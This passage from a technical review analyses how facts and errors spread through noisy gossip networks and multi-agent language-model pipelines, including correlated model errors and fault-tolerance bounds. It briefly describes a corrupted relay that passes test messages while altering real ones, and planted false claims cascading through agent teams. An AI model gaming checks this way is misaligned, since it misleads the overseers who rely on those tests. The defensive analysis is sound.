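before even one other agent can be moderately certain of the answer. With a single source and a fixed error rate, the time therefore grows in proportion to n instead of log n. An agent can hardly do better than wait until it happens to read the source itself. The bound holds even if the agents have unlimited computing power, know one another's identities and share a clock. Informing everyone reliably takes even longer, of order n·log n/(1−2ε)² rounds, as Clementi and colleagues proved.

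Uninformed agents create a difficulty because they have to display something. Suppose each message includes a mark for "I am the source", and a reader misreads this mark 5% of the time. In a million observations of a million agents, the reader sees the source about once and mistakes ordinary agents for the source about 50,000 times.

In push gossip, an agent with nothing to report sends nothing. Errors can change a message's contents but can't create a message, so nobody mistakes the agent's silence for an answer. Boczkowski and colleagues attribute the whole advantage of push over pull to this.

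They also show how pull gossip could recover it. Suppose five symbols are arranged in a row, with "fixed" at one end and "flexible" at the other, and a reader can only confuse neighbouring symbols. Uninformed agents display the middle symbol, which no single error can turn into either answer. The number of rounds needed for the fact to reach everyone is then of order log n. If readers can reliably recognize a source but misread everything else, the lower bound falls only to its cube root, which is still far above log n in a large population.

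Agents can agree much more easily than they can learn the truth. Clementi and colleagues proved that agents in noisy pull gossip can reach agreement in order log n/(1−2ε)² rounds by repeatedly taking majorities, but the opinion they agree on only has to be one that some agent held at the start. A million agents can therefore be unanimous long before they could have learned the fact from one source, so quick agreement is no evidence that they have learned it.

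Boczkowski and colleagues compared their theory with the behavior of desert ants, which cannot reliably tell an ant that is recruiting helpers from one that is just moving around. In 24 trials, ants that had found food took longer to recruit two nestmates when the group was larger. The theory predicts this, but the groups were small, and larger groups could slow recruitment for other reasons.

### Reading many agents per round

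If each agent reads h others per round, the lower bound is divided by h. *Fast and Robust Information Spreading in the Noisy PULL Model* (D'Archivio, Korman and colleagues, 2024) presents protocols that come close to this bound. With constant error rates, they inform everyone in on the order of (n/h)·log n rounds, or log n rounds when h is comparable to the population size n.

This saves time but doesn't reduce reading, because each agent still reads on the order of n·log n messages in total, whatever h is. Language models cost money for every token they read, so that much reading would be poor value in a large population.

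The simpler of the two protocols lets agents detect a source they cannot recognize. The source displays its true answer throughout. First, every uninformed agent displays "flexible", and everyone counts how often they read "fixed". Then every uninformed agent displays "fixed", and everyone counts how often they read "flexible". Errors contribute equally to both counts on average, so a difference between the counts points to the source's answer.

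Each agent's guess is still only slightly better than a coin toss, but the guesses are independent because no agent has used another's guess to form its own. The agents share their guesses and take repeated majorities only after they have all formed one. If they shared them earlier, the same early error could enter many guesses and make the majority less reliable.

The conference version of the same title, D'Archivio, Korman and colleagues (2026), describes the approach as "listen-then-amplify". Its main protocol uses two-bit messages, with one bit to mark sources and one for the answer, and needs no common starting time. It works even if the agents begin with false messages in memory, but they must know roughly how many agents there are and how noisy the messages are.

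### Models that answer without knowing

None of these papers studies language models, so the following is an inference. A call to a language model resembles a pull because another agent asks a question and the model returns text whether or not it has the information to answer.

Suppose a system asks 1,000 agents for the delivery date and only ten of them have read the contract. The other 990 usually reply "not stated", but 5% of the time they invent a date. The system receives about 50 invented dates and ten true ones. The true date is still the most common if the invented dates scatter over the year, but not if most of them are the last day of the month. The uninformed agents would have to invent a date less than 1% of the time to keep the number of invented dates below ten.

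The empty field described earlier, which a program does not count as a vote, would work like the middle symbol in Boczkowski and colleagues' example, as long as the relay leaves it empty instead of guessing.

The lower bound doesn't apply to most agent systems because it requires both random contacts and errors in every part of the message. A system with fixed roles can send the question to an agent that has the contract, and agents with stable connections can ask for confirmation or repeat a message.

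Feinerman and colleagues' waiting phases suit a large population with many errors. In a chain of three reliable agents, a relay has only one message to wait for, so staying silent would just delay it.

### A fact that changes while it spreads

All these protocols assume that the fact stays the same. If the customer changes the deadline, most agents still hold the old one, and a majority vote may restore the old deadline.

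*Characterizing Information Accuracy in Timeliness-Based Gossip Networks* (Tekez, Bastopcu and Gezici, 2026) studies a different rule, in which every message includes the version number of its information and an agent replaces its copy only with a newer version. Although messages arrive without errors, an agent with the newest version in the network may still be wrong because the source has changed since. An agent with an old version may also happen to be right, if the source has changed back.

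Take ten agents and a deadline that switches between "fixed" and "flexible" once a day on average. The source updates each agent about once a day, and each agent sends about one message a day to a random colleague. Tekez and colleagues' formulas give these long-run accuracies:

| Messages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| As described | 69% |
| Ten times as many messages between agents | 80% |
| Ten times as many messages from the source | 92% |

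Both changes add 90 messages a day, but the ones from the source raise accuracy about twice as much. Even if the agents exchanged messages instantly, accuracy could not rise above 91.7%, because the whole network would be only as up to date as its newest copy. Accuracy approaches 100% as the source sends more messages.

A monitor could not estimate accuracy from how often the agents give each answer. Tekez and colleagues prove that if the deadline is fixed 75% of the time, then on average 75% of the agents hold "fixed", no matter how fast the messages are. Message speed does affect whether they hold it at the right time.

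The rule would be risky with relays that alter facts. If a relay received the newest version and miswrote it, the wrong message would carry the highest version number and replace older, correct copies. Version numbers protect against stale information, so a system whose relays also make errors needs a way to compare several copies of the same version.

### Correcting one error without a central authority

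In *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols*, Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2026) study what agents can work out if at most one transmission goes wrong in the entire process. Each agent starts with one yes/no fact of its own. When two agents call each other, they exchange everything they hold.

Suppose the planner asks the intake agent about the deadline twice and hears "fixed" both times. The answer must be right, because a wrong answer would require two errors. If the two answers differ, a third call decides between them. A report relayed by other agents can also confirm the answer, provided one error could not explain both reports. The planner therefore has to reason about who could have heard the fact from whom.

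Errors can remain after all visible conflicts are gone. In one example with four agents, an agent receives a wrong value and passes it on to two others. It then calls the owner of the fact twice and corrects its own copy, but the other two still hold the wrong value. Every agent now has exactly one value for every fact, so a system that stops when no agent sees a contradiction would stop here, with two agents still wrong.

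If every pair of agents keeps calling each other, all of them eventually hold the right values and know that they do. They then stay in this state permanently. No central authority has to coordinate the calls.

The limit of one error is hard to guarantee. If each of 100 calls has an independent 1% chance of an error, there is a 26% chance of more than one. Two matching reports then no longer prove that what they say is true, because a language model that misreads the same clause twice would produce two matching reports that are both wrong.

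### Groups of language models that talk themselves out of the truth

Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, ran the most direct test of these dynamics among language models. In each group, 32 agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model released in 2024, judged whether a claim about the climate was true. A program assigned their starting opinions. In each of eight rounds, every agent wrote two sentences supporting its current opinion, read messages from some of the others and judged the claim again. The agents received no evidence apart from these messages and could not abstain.

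Fukushima varied the message capacity, which determines how many of the 31 other agents each agent reads. The average number read ranged from three or four to about ten.

Before running any groups, Fukushima put 31,824 separate questions to the model with different mixtures of messages. The answers fitted a simple rule in which each message shifts the log-odds of the answer by an amount that shrinks as the number of messages grows. The claim's wording also shifts the log-odds, even before the model reads any messages. From these measurements, Fukushima predicted that a group could not settle on the wrong answer if its agents read messages from fewer than 6.4 others on average, because each agent would then rely more on its own leaning towards the truth.

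The prediction failed. In 1,414 runs, the right side won less than half the time from every starting point and at every capacity. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started out right, it won only 28% to 45% of the runs. Reading less did help, as the theory predicted, but far too little for the right side to win most runs. When at most eight agents started out right, the groups that read the most settled on the wrong answer 98% of the time, and those that read the least did so 75% of the time.

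Fukushima traced the failure to the wording of the claims. With no messages to read, the model leaned towards the right answer on the calibration claims, with average log-odds equivalent to a probability of 72%. For the four claims in the experiment, the equivalent probabilities were only 54% to 63%. All four claims were also false, and messages that affirmed a claim moved the model about 1.4 times as much as messages that denied it. By Fukushima's fitted weights, an agent that reads six messages on each side picks the right answer only 31% to 40% of the time. The theory reproduced the outcomes well when Fukushima added the model's initial leaning on each claim and left the message weights unchanged.

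In a second experiment, Fukushima reversed the meaning of the four false claims, for example by changing "a non-problem, or even a benefit" to "a problem, and not a benefit". The groups again ended up affirming the claim, which was now the right answer. On average, 98% to 100% of the agents were right at the end, compared with 0% to 43% with the original wording.

This resembles the lopsided errors that break Fraigniaud and Natale's condition. The messages arrived intact, but the readers gave more weight to one side, so a majority for the truth could shrink from round to round. A group of such models may reach a different conclusion about a deadline when asked whether it is flexible than when asked whether it is fixed. Asking both questions would be an easy way to test for this bias.

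Another small model, Qwen3 8B, behaved more as the theory predicts. Depending on the claim, its groups either always found the truth or found it only if enough agents started out right. Predictions from single-agent measurements matched the observed pattern in 15 of 16 combinations of claim and capacity, and were within four percentage points of the tipping point on average. Fukushima computed the final predictions after the groups had run, but without using their results. The tipping point depended much more on the claim than on the number of messages agents read. For one claim, about 19% of agents had to start out right, which fell to 17% when agents read fewer messages. For another claim, the tipping point was about 70%.

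The bias towards affirmative messages may fade in larger models. In Llama 3.3 70B, affirming messages had 1.03 times the influence of denying ones, but the uncertainty ranges from 0.66 to 1.64, and Fukushima tested this model only on single questions. No one has tested whether groups of today's much stronger models would keep a 75% majority for the truth.

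## Errors that relays share

A vote removes errors only if the voters rarely get the same fact wrong. Language models can make the same errors because their training texts overlap, they may all work from one faulty brief, and they often read one another's answers.

### How many voters a group is worth

Suppose that each of m relays is wrong about a fact with probability ε. If two of them err independently, both are wrong with probability ε². The correlation ρ measures how far the real figure departs from this:

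P(both wrong) = ε² + ρ·ε(1−ε)

The correlation between two relays' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the relays always go wrong together. At an error rate of 5%, two independent relays are both wrong about one fact in 400. With ρ = 0.3, they are both wrong about one in 60.

Correlation makes the outcome of a vote more erratic. Each vote varies on its own and also together with the m−1 others, so the share of wrong votes has the variance

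ε(1−ε)·(1 + (m−1)ρ) / m

Independent voters would have a variance of ε(1−ε) divided by their number. The group therefore fluctuates as much as a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is

m / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

This expression gives the effective number of independent voters. Ten relays with ρ = 0.3 count as 2.7 independent ones. As m grows, the expression approaches 1/ρ, so no number of relays with ρ = 0.3 counts as more than about 3.3. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits the result to Boland and Ladha, who studied jury votes around 1990.

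The effective number measures how much a vote fluctuates, which is only a rough guide to how often the majority is wrong. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a fuller model, in which each fact has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and the relays err independently at that rate. With an average error rate of 5% and ρ = 0.3, a majority of three is wrong 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for independent relays. Even with infinitely many relays, the majority is wrong 1.9% of the time, because each relay is more likely to be wrong than right on 1.9% of the facts.

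Correlations between pairs can also fail to show how errors combine in larger groups. For example, three relays could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If the number of wrong relays is always odd, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, and the majority is wrong equally often. If the number is always even, all three are never wrong together, but the majority is wrong three-quarters of the time. The formula gives three effective voters in both cases.

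*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models in a group fail together. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted shared failure on only 2.3%. Voting could not have solved those 17 problems, because no model proposed the right answer.

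### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' errors. It covers 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to about 12,000 questions from HuggingFace's public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on HuggingFace. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

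Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because test writers include tempting wrong options. But contracts contain tempting wrong dates too. The overlap can also be larger. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. (Weaker models outvoting the best one probably explains part of the shortfall.)

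Studies from 2026 measured the correlation itself. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Chen tested 15 models on hard multiple-choice questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models decide how bets on real events had turned out, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts. Applying the formula to their average correlations gives:

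| Task | Models | Average correlation | Effective voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 15 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Settling bets | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The three models that settled bets were each right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have improved accuracy by about nine percentage points, but it improved accuracy by one. Among human forecasters, error correlations are typically 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*.

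Different models can all agree and still be wrong. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Ambiguity in the sentence pairs explains little of this overlap in errors. Many of the pairs are ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but even on the pairs where at least 80 people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent voters.

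All these tasks require knowledge or judgment. Copying a clearly written deadline gives relays less opportunity to repeat a common misconception, so their errors may overlap less. An ambiguous clause is more like Kohli's sentence pairs, and several models may well misread it the same way.

### Different vendors, sizes and prompts

Using models from different companies helps a little. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by two percentage points on Helm and seven on HuggingFace. Models with the same architecture or similar sizes also agreed more often.

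More accurate models also tend to share more wrong answers. On Helm, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models did. Models from different companies may therefore make more similar mistakes as they improve. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement of a link between the two.

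Newer models show the same pattern. In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same company had an average correlation of 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs, but the three most closely correlated pairs were all between models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each company reduced the effective number of voters from 2.2 to 1.9. Chen's figures on the hard questions are 0.40 within a model family and 0.38 across families. On an easier mixture, they are 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families.

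Models can be less correlated and still share almost as many errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. A simple trained classifier read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share did not fall at all.

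The first term in the formula for two wrong relays is the product of their error rates. It remains even when their errors are uncorrelated, and it accounted for about half of the shared errors in these experiments. A second model that is less similar to the first but wrong more often may therefore catch no more mistakes than a more similar one would, so designers should consider accuracy before similarity.

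Choosing relays whose texts differ in structure may reduce the errors they share. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compressed together. Two texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. After correcting for length and the mix of characters, they found that models whose texts had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Differences in meaning did not predict shared errors once they accounted for structure. Groups of five models chosen by this measure, which needs no answer key, did modestly better under majority vote, giving about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

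Changing the prompt had even less effect in most tests. Rewording the question or adding randomness left Kohli's effective number at 2.2, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) gave copies of one model different strategies for olympiad problems, such as working backwards. Eight copies with the same prompt solved 39.3 of 50 problems on average, and groups with mixed strategies solved between 38 and 40. The alternative strategies were weaker, which cancelled any benefit from variety.

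Assigning roles may work better if one of them is a skeptic. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the errors of an "advocate" and a "domain expert" had a correlation of 0.86, so the second role added almost nothing. The skeptic's errors had a correlation with the advocate's of 0.52 overall and 0.29 on one dataset, but on two others they correlated strongly with those of the other roles.

### Errors that agents pick up from one another

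The models in most of these studies never saw one another's answers. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), for example, models asked separately for trading advice erred in the same direction, by being too optimistic. Such shared errors exist before agents exchange any messages. They can also come from a common source, as when writers from three companies copy the same wrong date from the planner.

Agents that start out independent can also come to share errors by reading each other's answers. Suppose three independent agents are each wrong 5% of the time. The second and third each read the first agent's answer and, with probability c, adopt it in place of their own. The correlation between the first agent's errors and those of each other agent is then c, and the correlation between the other two agents' errors is c². With c = ½, the three agents are equivalent to about 1.6 independent voters.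 Each is still wrong 5% of the time, so monitoring only their accuracy would not reveal the change.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) models this process in more detail. An agent is more likely to adopt a claim if the sender is confident or influential in the network, and less likely if the claim disagrees with its own answer. In the experiments, six agents running three recent models answered 1,317 questions over five rounds, reading their neighbours' previous answers in each round.

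To see whether errors spread, Jamshidi divided the share of false claims in the last round by the share in the first. Without interference, the ratio was 0.94 in one table and 1.00 in another, so agents did not add false claims by reading one another. When one agent planted false claims at the start, the ratio rose to 1.28. With planted claims, the ratio also varied by network, from 1.18 when the agents formed a ring to 1.37 when everyone read everyone and 1.45 when a few agents served as hubs. These ratios don't show whether the agents hold the same false claims, so they are only indirect evidence of correlation.

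A designer can separate the two kinds of overlap by asking every agent to answer before it reads any other answers. Errors the agents share at that point come from training or from the common source, and any later increase in shared errors comes from reading each other's answers. Counting only the first answers as votes keeps out the errors that agents pick up from each other. The gossip protocols of D'Archivio and colleagues are similar in that all agents form a guess before any of them shares one.

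### When every chain has the same unknown bias

Even perfectly independent errors can defeat a reader who does not know how often they occur. Jackson and colleagues prove this for a reader with every other advantage. Their premises are:

1. The reader is a perfect Bayesian. It starts with some probability that the answer is "yes" and updates it without mistakes.
2. It hears from as many chains as it likes. Each has its own source, and errors in different chains are independent.
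3. Every chain has the same number of hops n, and the reader knows n.
4. Each hop turns "yes" into "no" with probability a and "no" into "yes" with probability b, both below one half. The reader is slightly unsure of the balance between these rates, and considers every value in some range possible, however narrow the range.

Let M = 1−a−b, and let r = b/(a+b), which is the share of messages that read "yes" at the end of a very long chain. The formula for unequal rates, given earlier, says that the share of messages reading "yes" after n hops is

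r + (1−r)·M^n if the true answer is "yes"

r − r·M^n if the true answer is "no"

The two shares differ by M^n. A reader that knows r can tell which one it is seeing, given enough chains. Without r, even infinitely many chains give it only the exact share, which may fit either answer depending on the value of r.

For example, suppose that a and b add up to 4% and that 60% of the messages say "yes, the deadline is fixed". These rates fit the observation equally well:

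| Hops | If the deadline is fixed | If the deadline is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "yes" to "no" 1.84%, "no" to "yes" 2.16% | "yes" to "no" 1.24%, "no" to "yes" 2.76% |
| 100 | "yes" to "no" 1.63%, "no" to "yes" 2.37% | "yes" to "no" 1.56%, "no" to "yes" 2.44% |

At 50 hops, the reader has to know the rates to within about half a percentage point to tell a true "yes" from a bias towards "yes". At 100 hops, the reader has to distinguish 2.37% from 2.44%. Running another million chains would confirm the 60% but would not show whether it came from a true "yes" or from bias.

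The reader can still compare how plausible the two pairs of rates were beforehand. But as the chains get longer, the two pairs move closer together until they are equally plausible. The messages then favour neither answer, and the reader ends up with the probability it started with, however fast the number of chains grows.

How soon this happens depends on how uncertain the reader is about the rates. Suppose the reader knows that they add up to 4% and that each lies between 1.8% and 2.2%, with every value in that range equally likely. Up to 58 hops, only one explanation ever fits within the range, so the reader can always determine the answer from unlimited chains. At 100 hops, the reader can do so 17% of the time and otherwise learns nothing. At 200 hops, the reader can do so 0.3% of the time.

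If a reader is unsure of the rates, a "yes" from one chain suggests a bias towards "yes", which makes a "yes" from the next chain more likely. To this reader the chains are correlated, even though their errors are independent. With the range above, the correlation is only about 0.003, but it caps the effective number of voters at about 300, however many chains there are. Over 100 hops, a vote among independent chains needs about 3,500.

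Short chains are much safer. If M^n is above one half, more than half of the messages agree with the true answer whatever the bias, so a majority over enough chains is right. With error rates that add up to 4%, this holds for up to 16 hops, and many agent systems have fewer. Jackson and colleagues note that readers who start with the same beliefs can end up disagreeing, because those near the sources learn the truth while distant ones barely change their minds.

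Comparing messages from chains of different lengths also helps, provided the reader knows the lengths, for example from a hop count attached to each message, and all the chains have the same error rates. As messages travel further, the share of "yes" messages drifts towards r, falling if the true answer is "yes" and rising if it is "no". In the example at 50 hops, ten more hops would lower the share from 60% to 58% if the deadline is fixed and raise it to 63% if it is flexible.

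### Measuring the bias with test messages

The theorem assumes that the reader can't find out the rates, but a system designer often can, by sending messages with known answers through the same chains and checking how they arrive. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend that when one model grades another, the errors of each pair of models be measured against known answers.

In the 50-hop example, the designer would send test messages for deadlines that really are fixed. If the disputed deadline is also fixed, the tests should arrive as "yes" as often as the real messages do, 60% of the time. If the disputed deadline is flexible, the bias towards "yes" must be stronger, and the tests should arrive as "yes" 73% of the time. About 240 tests can distinguish the two cases with 98% reliability.

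The number of tests needed rises steeply with depth, because the difference between the two figures is again M^n. The same reliability takes about 14,000 tests at 100 hops and 49 million at 200. Calibration therefore extends the useful length of a chain but does not remove the limit.

Some biases can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and two models that both do so share an error. A system could likewise send "the deadline is fixed" and "the deadline is flexible" through separate sets of chains. If the relays are biased towards "yes" whatever the claim, both claims benefit equally, and with enough chains the true one still gets the larger share of "yes" answers. The comparison fails if the relays are biased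 towards a flexible deadline, as in the handoffs that softened requirements into suggestions.

Correcting a general bias can remove many shared errors. The models in Gorbett and colleagues' study said "yes" too readily, and pairs of them accepted 30.2% of false claims. That share fell to 13.3% when the researchers raised the threshold for a "yes" so that the models accepted claims about as often as the trained classifiers did.

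The remaining errors were mistakes about particular claims, which an average correction does not fix. Asking the models about opposite claims revealed between 30% and 78% of these shared errors, depending on the dataset. In most of the others, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks exactly like a correct answer. Kohli also gave more weight to the models that did better on questions with known answers. This and another standard method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

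Calibration also fails when the test messages differ from the real ones, as they did in Fukushima's experiment. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank claims that two models had both accepted, with the likely errors first. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets. Guessing would achieve 50%.

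The safest tests are therefore real briefs whose facts a person has checked, with the same format and kinds of ambiguity as the rest of the traffic. The measured rates apply only to the models and prompts that produced them, so an update to either requires new tests. A corrupted relay that recognizes the tests can pass them all and alter only other messages.

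## Corrupted relays and cascading errors

A corrupted relay need not follow any error rate, so the classical theory of fault-tolerant networks uses a limit on the number of corrupted relays instead of probabilities. The limit is the largest number a network can contain while an honest receiver can still be sure of the fact, whatever the corrupted relays send.

### Counting routes and agents

Suppose the deadline reaches the scheduler by routes that share no relay. At most f relays are corrupted, and for now the others copy perfectly. With two routes and one corrupted relay, the scheduler may face this:

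- contract → planner A → scheduler: "12 March"
- contract → planner B → scheduler: "19 March"

The scheduler would receive the same two messages if the contract's date were 19 March and planner A were corrupted, so comparing them cannot reveal the true date. A third separate route lets the scheduler accept the majority date, because one corrupted relay can alter only one of the three messages. Reliable delivery despite up to f corrupted relays needs 2f+1 separate routes, so that at least f+1 messages are correct and at most f are wrong. With only f+1 routes, at least one message is correct, so if all the messages agree, they are all correct. If they disagree, the scheduler knows there is an error but may be unable to tell which message is correct.

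The routes to the scheduler have to be separate all the way back to the contract. If three planners work from the same intake agent's brief, the scheduler has only one independent route, because that agent can mislead all three.

These counts don't depend on depth, but in practice uncorrupted relays also make errors. Suppose three routes of ten hops carry a yes/no fact, one route ends in a corrupted relay, and every uncorrupted hop has a 1% error rate. The majority is right only if both uncorrupted routes are right, which happens 83% of the time. A single route with no corrupted relay would be right 91% of the time. With five routes, one of them corrupted, the majority is right 96% of the time.

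A harder problem arises when several agents act on the fact and must all act on the same version of it. Perhaps the scheduler books the delivery while a writer notifies the customer. Agreement means that all honest agents settle on the same date, and that this is the planner's date if the planner is honest. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that, without signatures, this requires more than 3f agents. Three agents cannot cope with even one corrupted member:

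- planner → scheduler: "12 March"
- planner → writer: "19 March"
- writer → scheduler: "the planner told me 19 March"

The scheduler cannot tell whether the planner sent two different dates or the writer is misreporting. If the writer is corrupted, the scheduler must keep 12 March, since an honest planner sent it. The scheduler sees the same messages if the planner is corrupted, so it must keep 12 March then too. By the same reasoning, the writer must keep 19 March, so when the planner is corrupted, the two honest agents act on different dates.

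With a fourth agent, the honest agents can agree even if one agent is corrupted. The planner sends the date to three agents, each tells the other two what it received, and each takes the majority of the three versions. If the planner is corrupted, the other three agents still hold the same three versions and so reach the same result. If one of the three is corrupted, each of the other two still holds two true versions, which form a majority. Tolerating f corrupted agents takes at least f+1 rounds of exchange in the worst case.

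### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that a sender computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. If the intake agent signs its brief, a corrupted relay can withhold the brief but can't change it unnoticed. Signatures thus turn alterations into losses, which are much easier to survive:

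| Requirement with f corrupted relays or agents | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Separate routes to deliver a fact | 2f+1 | f+1 |
| Agents to agree on one sender's message | 3f+1 | f+2 |

With signatures, one honest route is enough for delivery. Agreement also gets easier, because the writer and the scheduler can catch a planner that signs two different dates by comparing messages. With f corrupted agents, the minimum total is f+2 only because agreement requires at least two honest agents. This minimum also assumes a known limit on delays. If agents can't distinguish a slow message from a withheld one, they need more than 3f agents in total, even with signatures.

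All of this depends on relays forwarding the exact text, but language model relays usually rewrite it. Once the planner has turned the brief into a task list, the intake agent's signature no longer matches, so the planner signs the new text instead. That signature proves that the planner wrote "19 March" and that nobody has changed it since, but not that this is the date in the contract. An attacker who takes control of the planner can also sign false text, because the planner's key still produces valid signatures.

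A chain of signed paraphrases lets an investigator find the hop at which the date changed afterwards. To protect the date in transit, the intake agent would have to sign it as a separate field, and a program would have to copy that field unchanged alongside every paraphrase. Even then, the signature guarantees only the date the intake agent read, and the agent may have misread it.

### When honest relays pass the error on

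The classical bounds assume that the number of corrupted relays is fixed in advance. Honest language model agents complicate this assumption because they may adopt a false claim they read and repeat it, as Zeng's relays did with a planted name. One corrupted message can then lead many honest agents to spread the false claim.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this like the spread of an infection. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the false claim by round t. The network matrix A has an entry a_ij of 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages, and 0 otherwise. The adoption rate β is the probability that reading one carrier's message makes an agent adopt the claim, and the recovery rate δ is the probability that a carrier drops it again in a given round. Then

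s_i(t+1) = (1−δ)·s_i(t) + (1−s_i(t))·[1 − Π_j (1 − β·a_ij·s_j(t))]

The first term covers carriers that haven't recovered. The second covers agents that had not adopted the claim, multiplied by the chance that at least one message persuades them. The product assumes each message is an independent attempt to persuade.

While carriers are rare, the attempts hardly overlap and their probabilities simply add up. The whole network then follows

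s(t+1) ≈ ((1−δ)·I + β·A)·s(t)

where I is the identity matrix. Repeated multiplication by A makes the numbers grow, in the long run, by a factor ρ(A) each time. This is the spectral radius of A, and it also measures how fast the number of possible paths through the network grows with each extra hop. The claim therefore grows at first if 1 − δ + β·ρ(A) exceeds 1, which means

β·ρ(A) > δ

In a full mesh of five agents, where everyone reads everyone else, each path can continue in four ways, so ρ(A) = 4. In a star, where one hub exchanges messages with four workers, a path can continue in one way from a worker and four ways from the hub. The number of paths therefore grows by an average factor of √4 = 2 per hop, so ρ(A) = 2. In a one-way chain of five agents, no path is longer than four hops, so ρ(A) = 0.

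To estimate the two rates, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in groups of five agents and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran each network 20 times:

| Network | ρ(A) | β | δ | β·ρ(A) | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

In the mesh, β·ρ(A) is about 60 times δ, and the model predicts that the number of carriers will multiply by nearly 2.5 per round at first. The adoption rate would have to fall below 0.6% to prevent early growth.

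The close fit between the model's curves and the data is only weak support for the model, because each curve has two adjustable rates and only four points to match. The fitted β may also be higher than it would be for a doubtful date, because a meaningless codeword gives an agent no reason to object.

Xie and colleagues ran a more realistic test in six popular frameworks for building agent teams. The first agent's instructions included an outdated notice about a data source that had moved. The notice spread to every agent in five of the frameworks and to 89% of agents in the sixth, even though some of the teams included a reviewer.

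### Where the criterion fails

For the one-way chain, the criterion rules out growth at any adoption rate, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. This is because the criterion describes what happens if the agents keep exchanging messages indefinitely. No later agent can reinfect the first one, so the codeword eventually disappears from the first agent, then from the second, and so on. But with a recovery rate of 0.5% per round, it takes about 140 rounds for the first agent to have a 50% chance of having dropped the codeword, and a workflow that runs once ends long before then.

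In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) derive a similar threshold, but it requires that every agent be able to reach every other, directly or through intermediaries, which excludes the chain. They add that a cascade's final size and any temporary growth can depend on the network even when the threshold does not.

The criterion can also predict that a claim will spread when it barely does. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into single claims and blocks those it classifies as false. Under the filter's strictest setting, the adoption rate in a star of four agents fell to 0.04 and the fitted recovery rate was zero. With ρ(A) = 1.73, the criterion still predicts growth, though only by 7% per round, but just 4% of the agents held the planted claim at the end.

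The criterion also does not account for where an error starts. In two star-shaped teams, a claim planted in the hub reached every agent, while the same claim planted in a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one team and 15.9% in the other. Within each team, the matrix and ρ(A) were the same wherever the claim was planted. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic for early analysis and do not offer it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

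Designers of one-way workflows can use the probability that an error survives every hop to the agent that acts on it. If the error starts with the first agent in a five-agent chain and each later agent adopts it with probability 0.92, it reaches the last agent with probability 0.92⁴, or about 72%.

### Links carry votes as well as errors

Cutting links slows a cascade but leaves each agent with fewer answers to compare. Niu and colleagues combine the two effects in a model where agents err independently and each takes one majority vote over its own answer and those of its neighbours. If 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours for its majority to be right 90% of the time.

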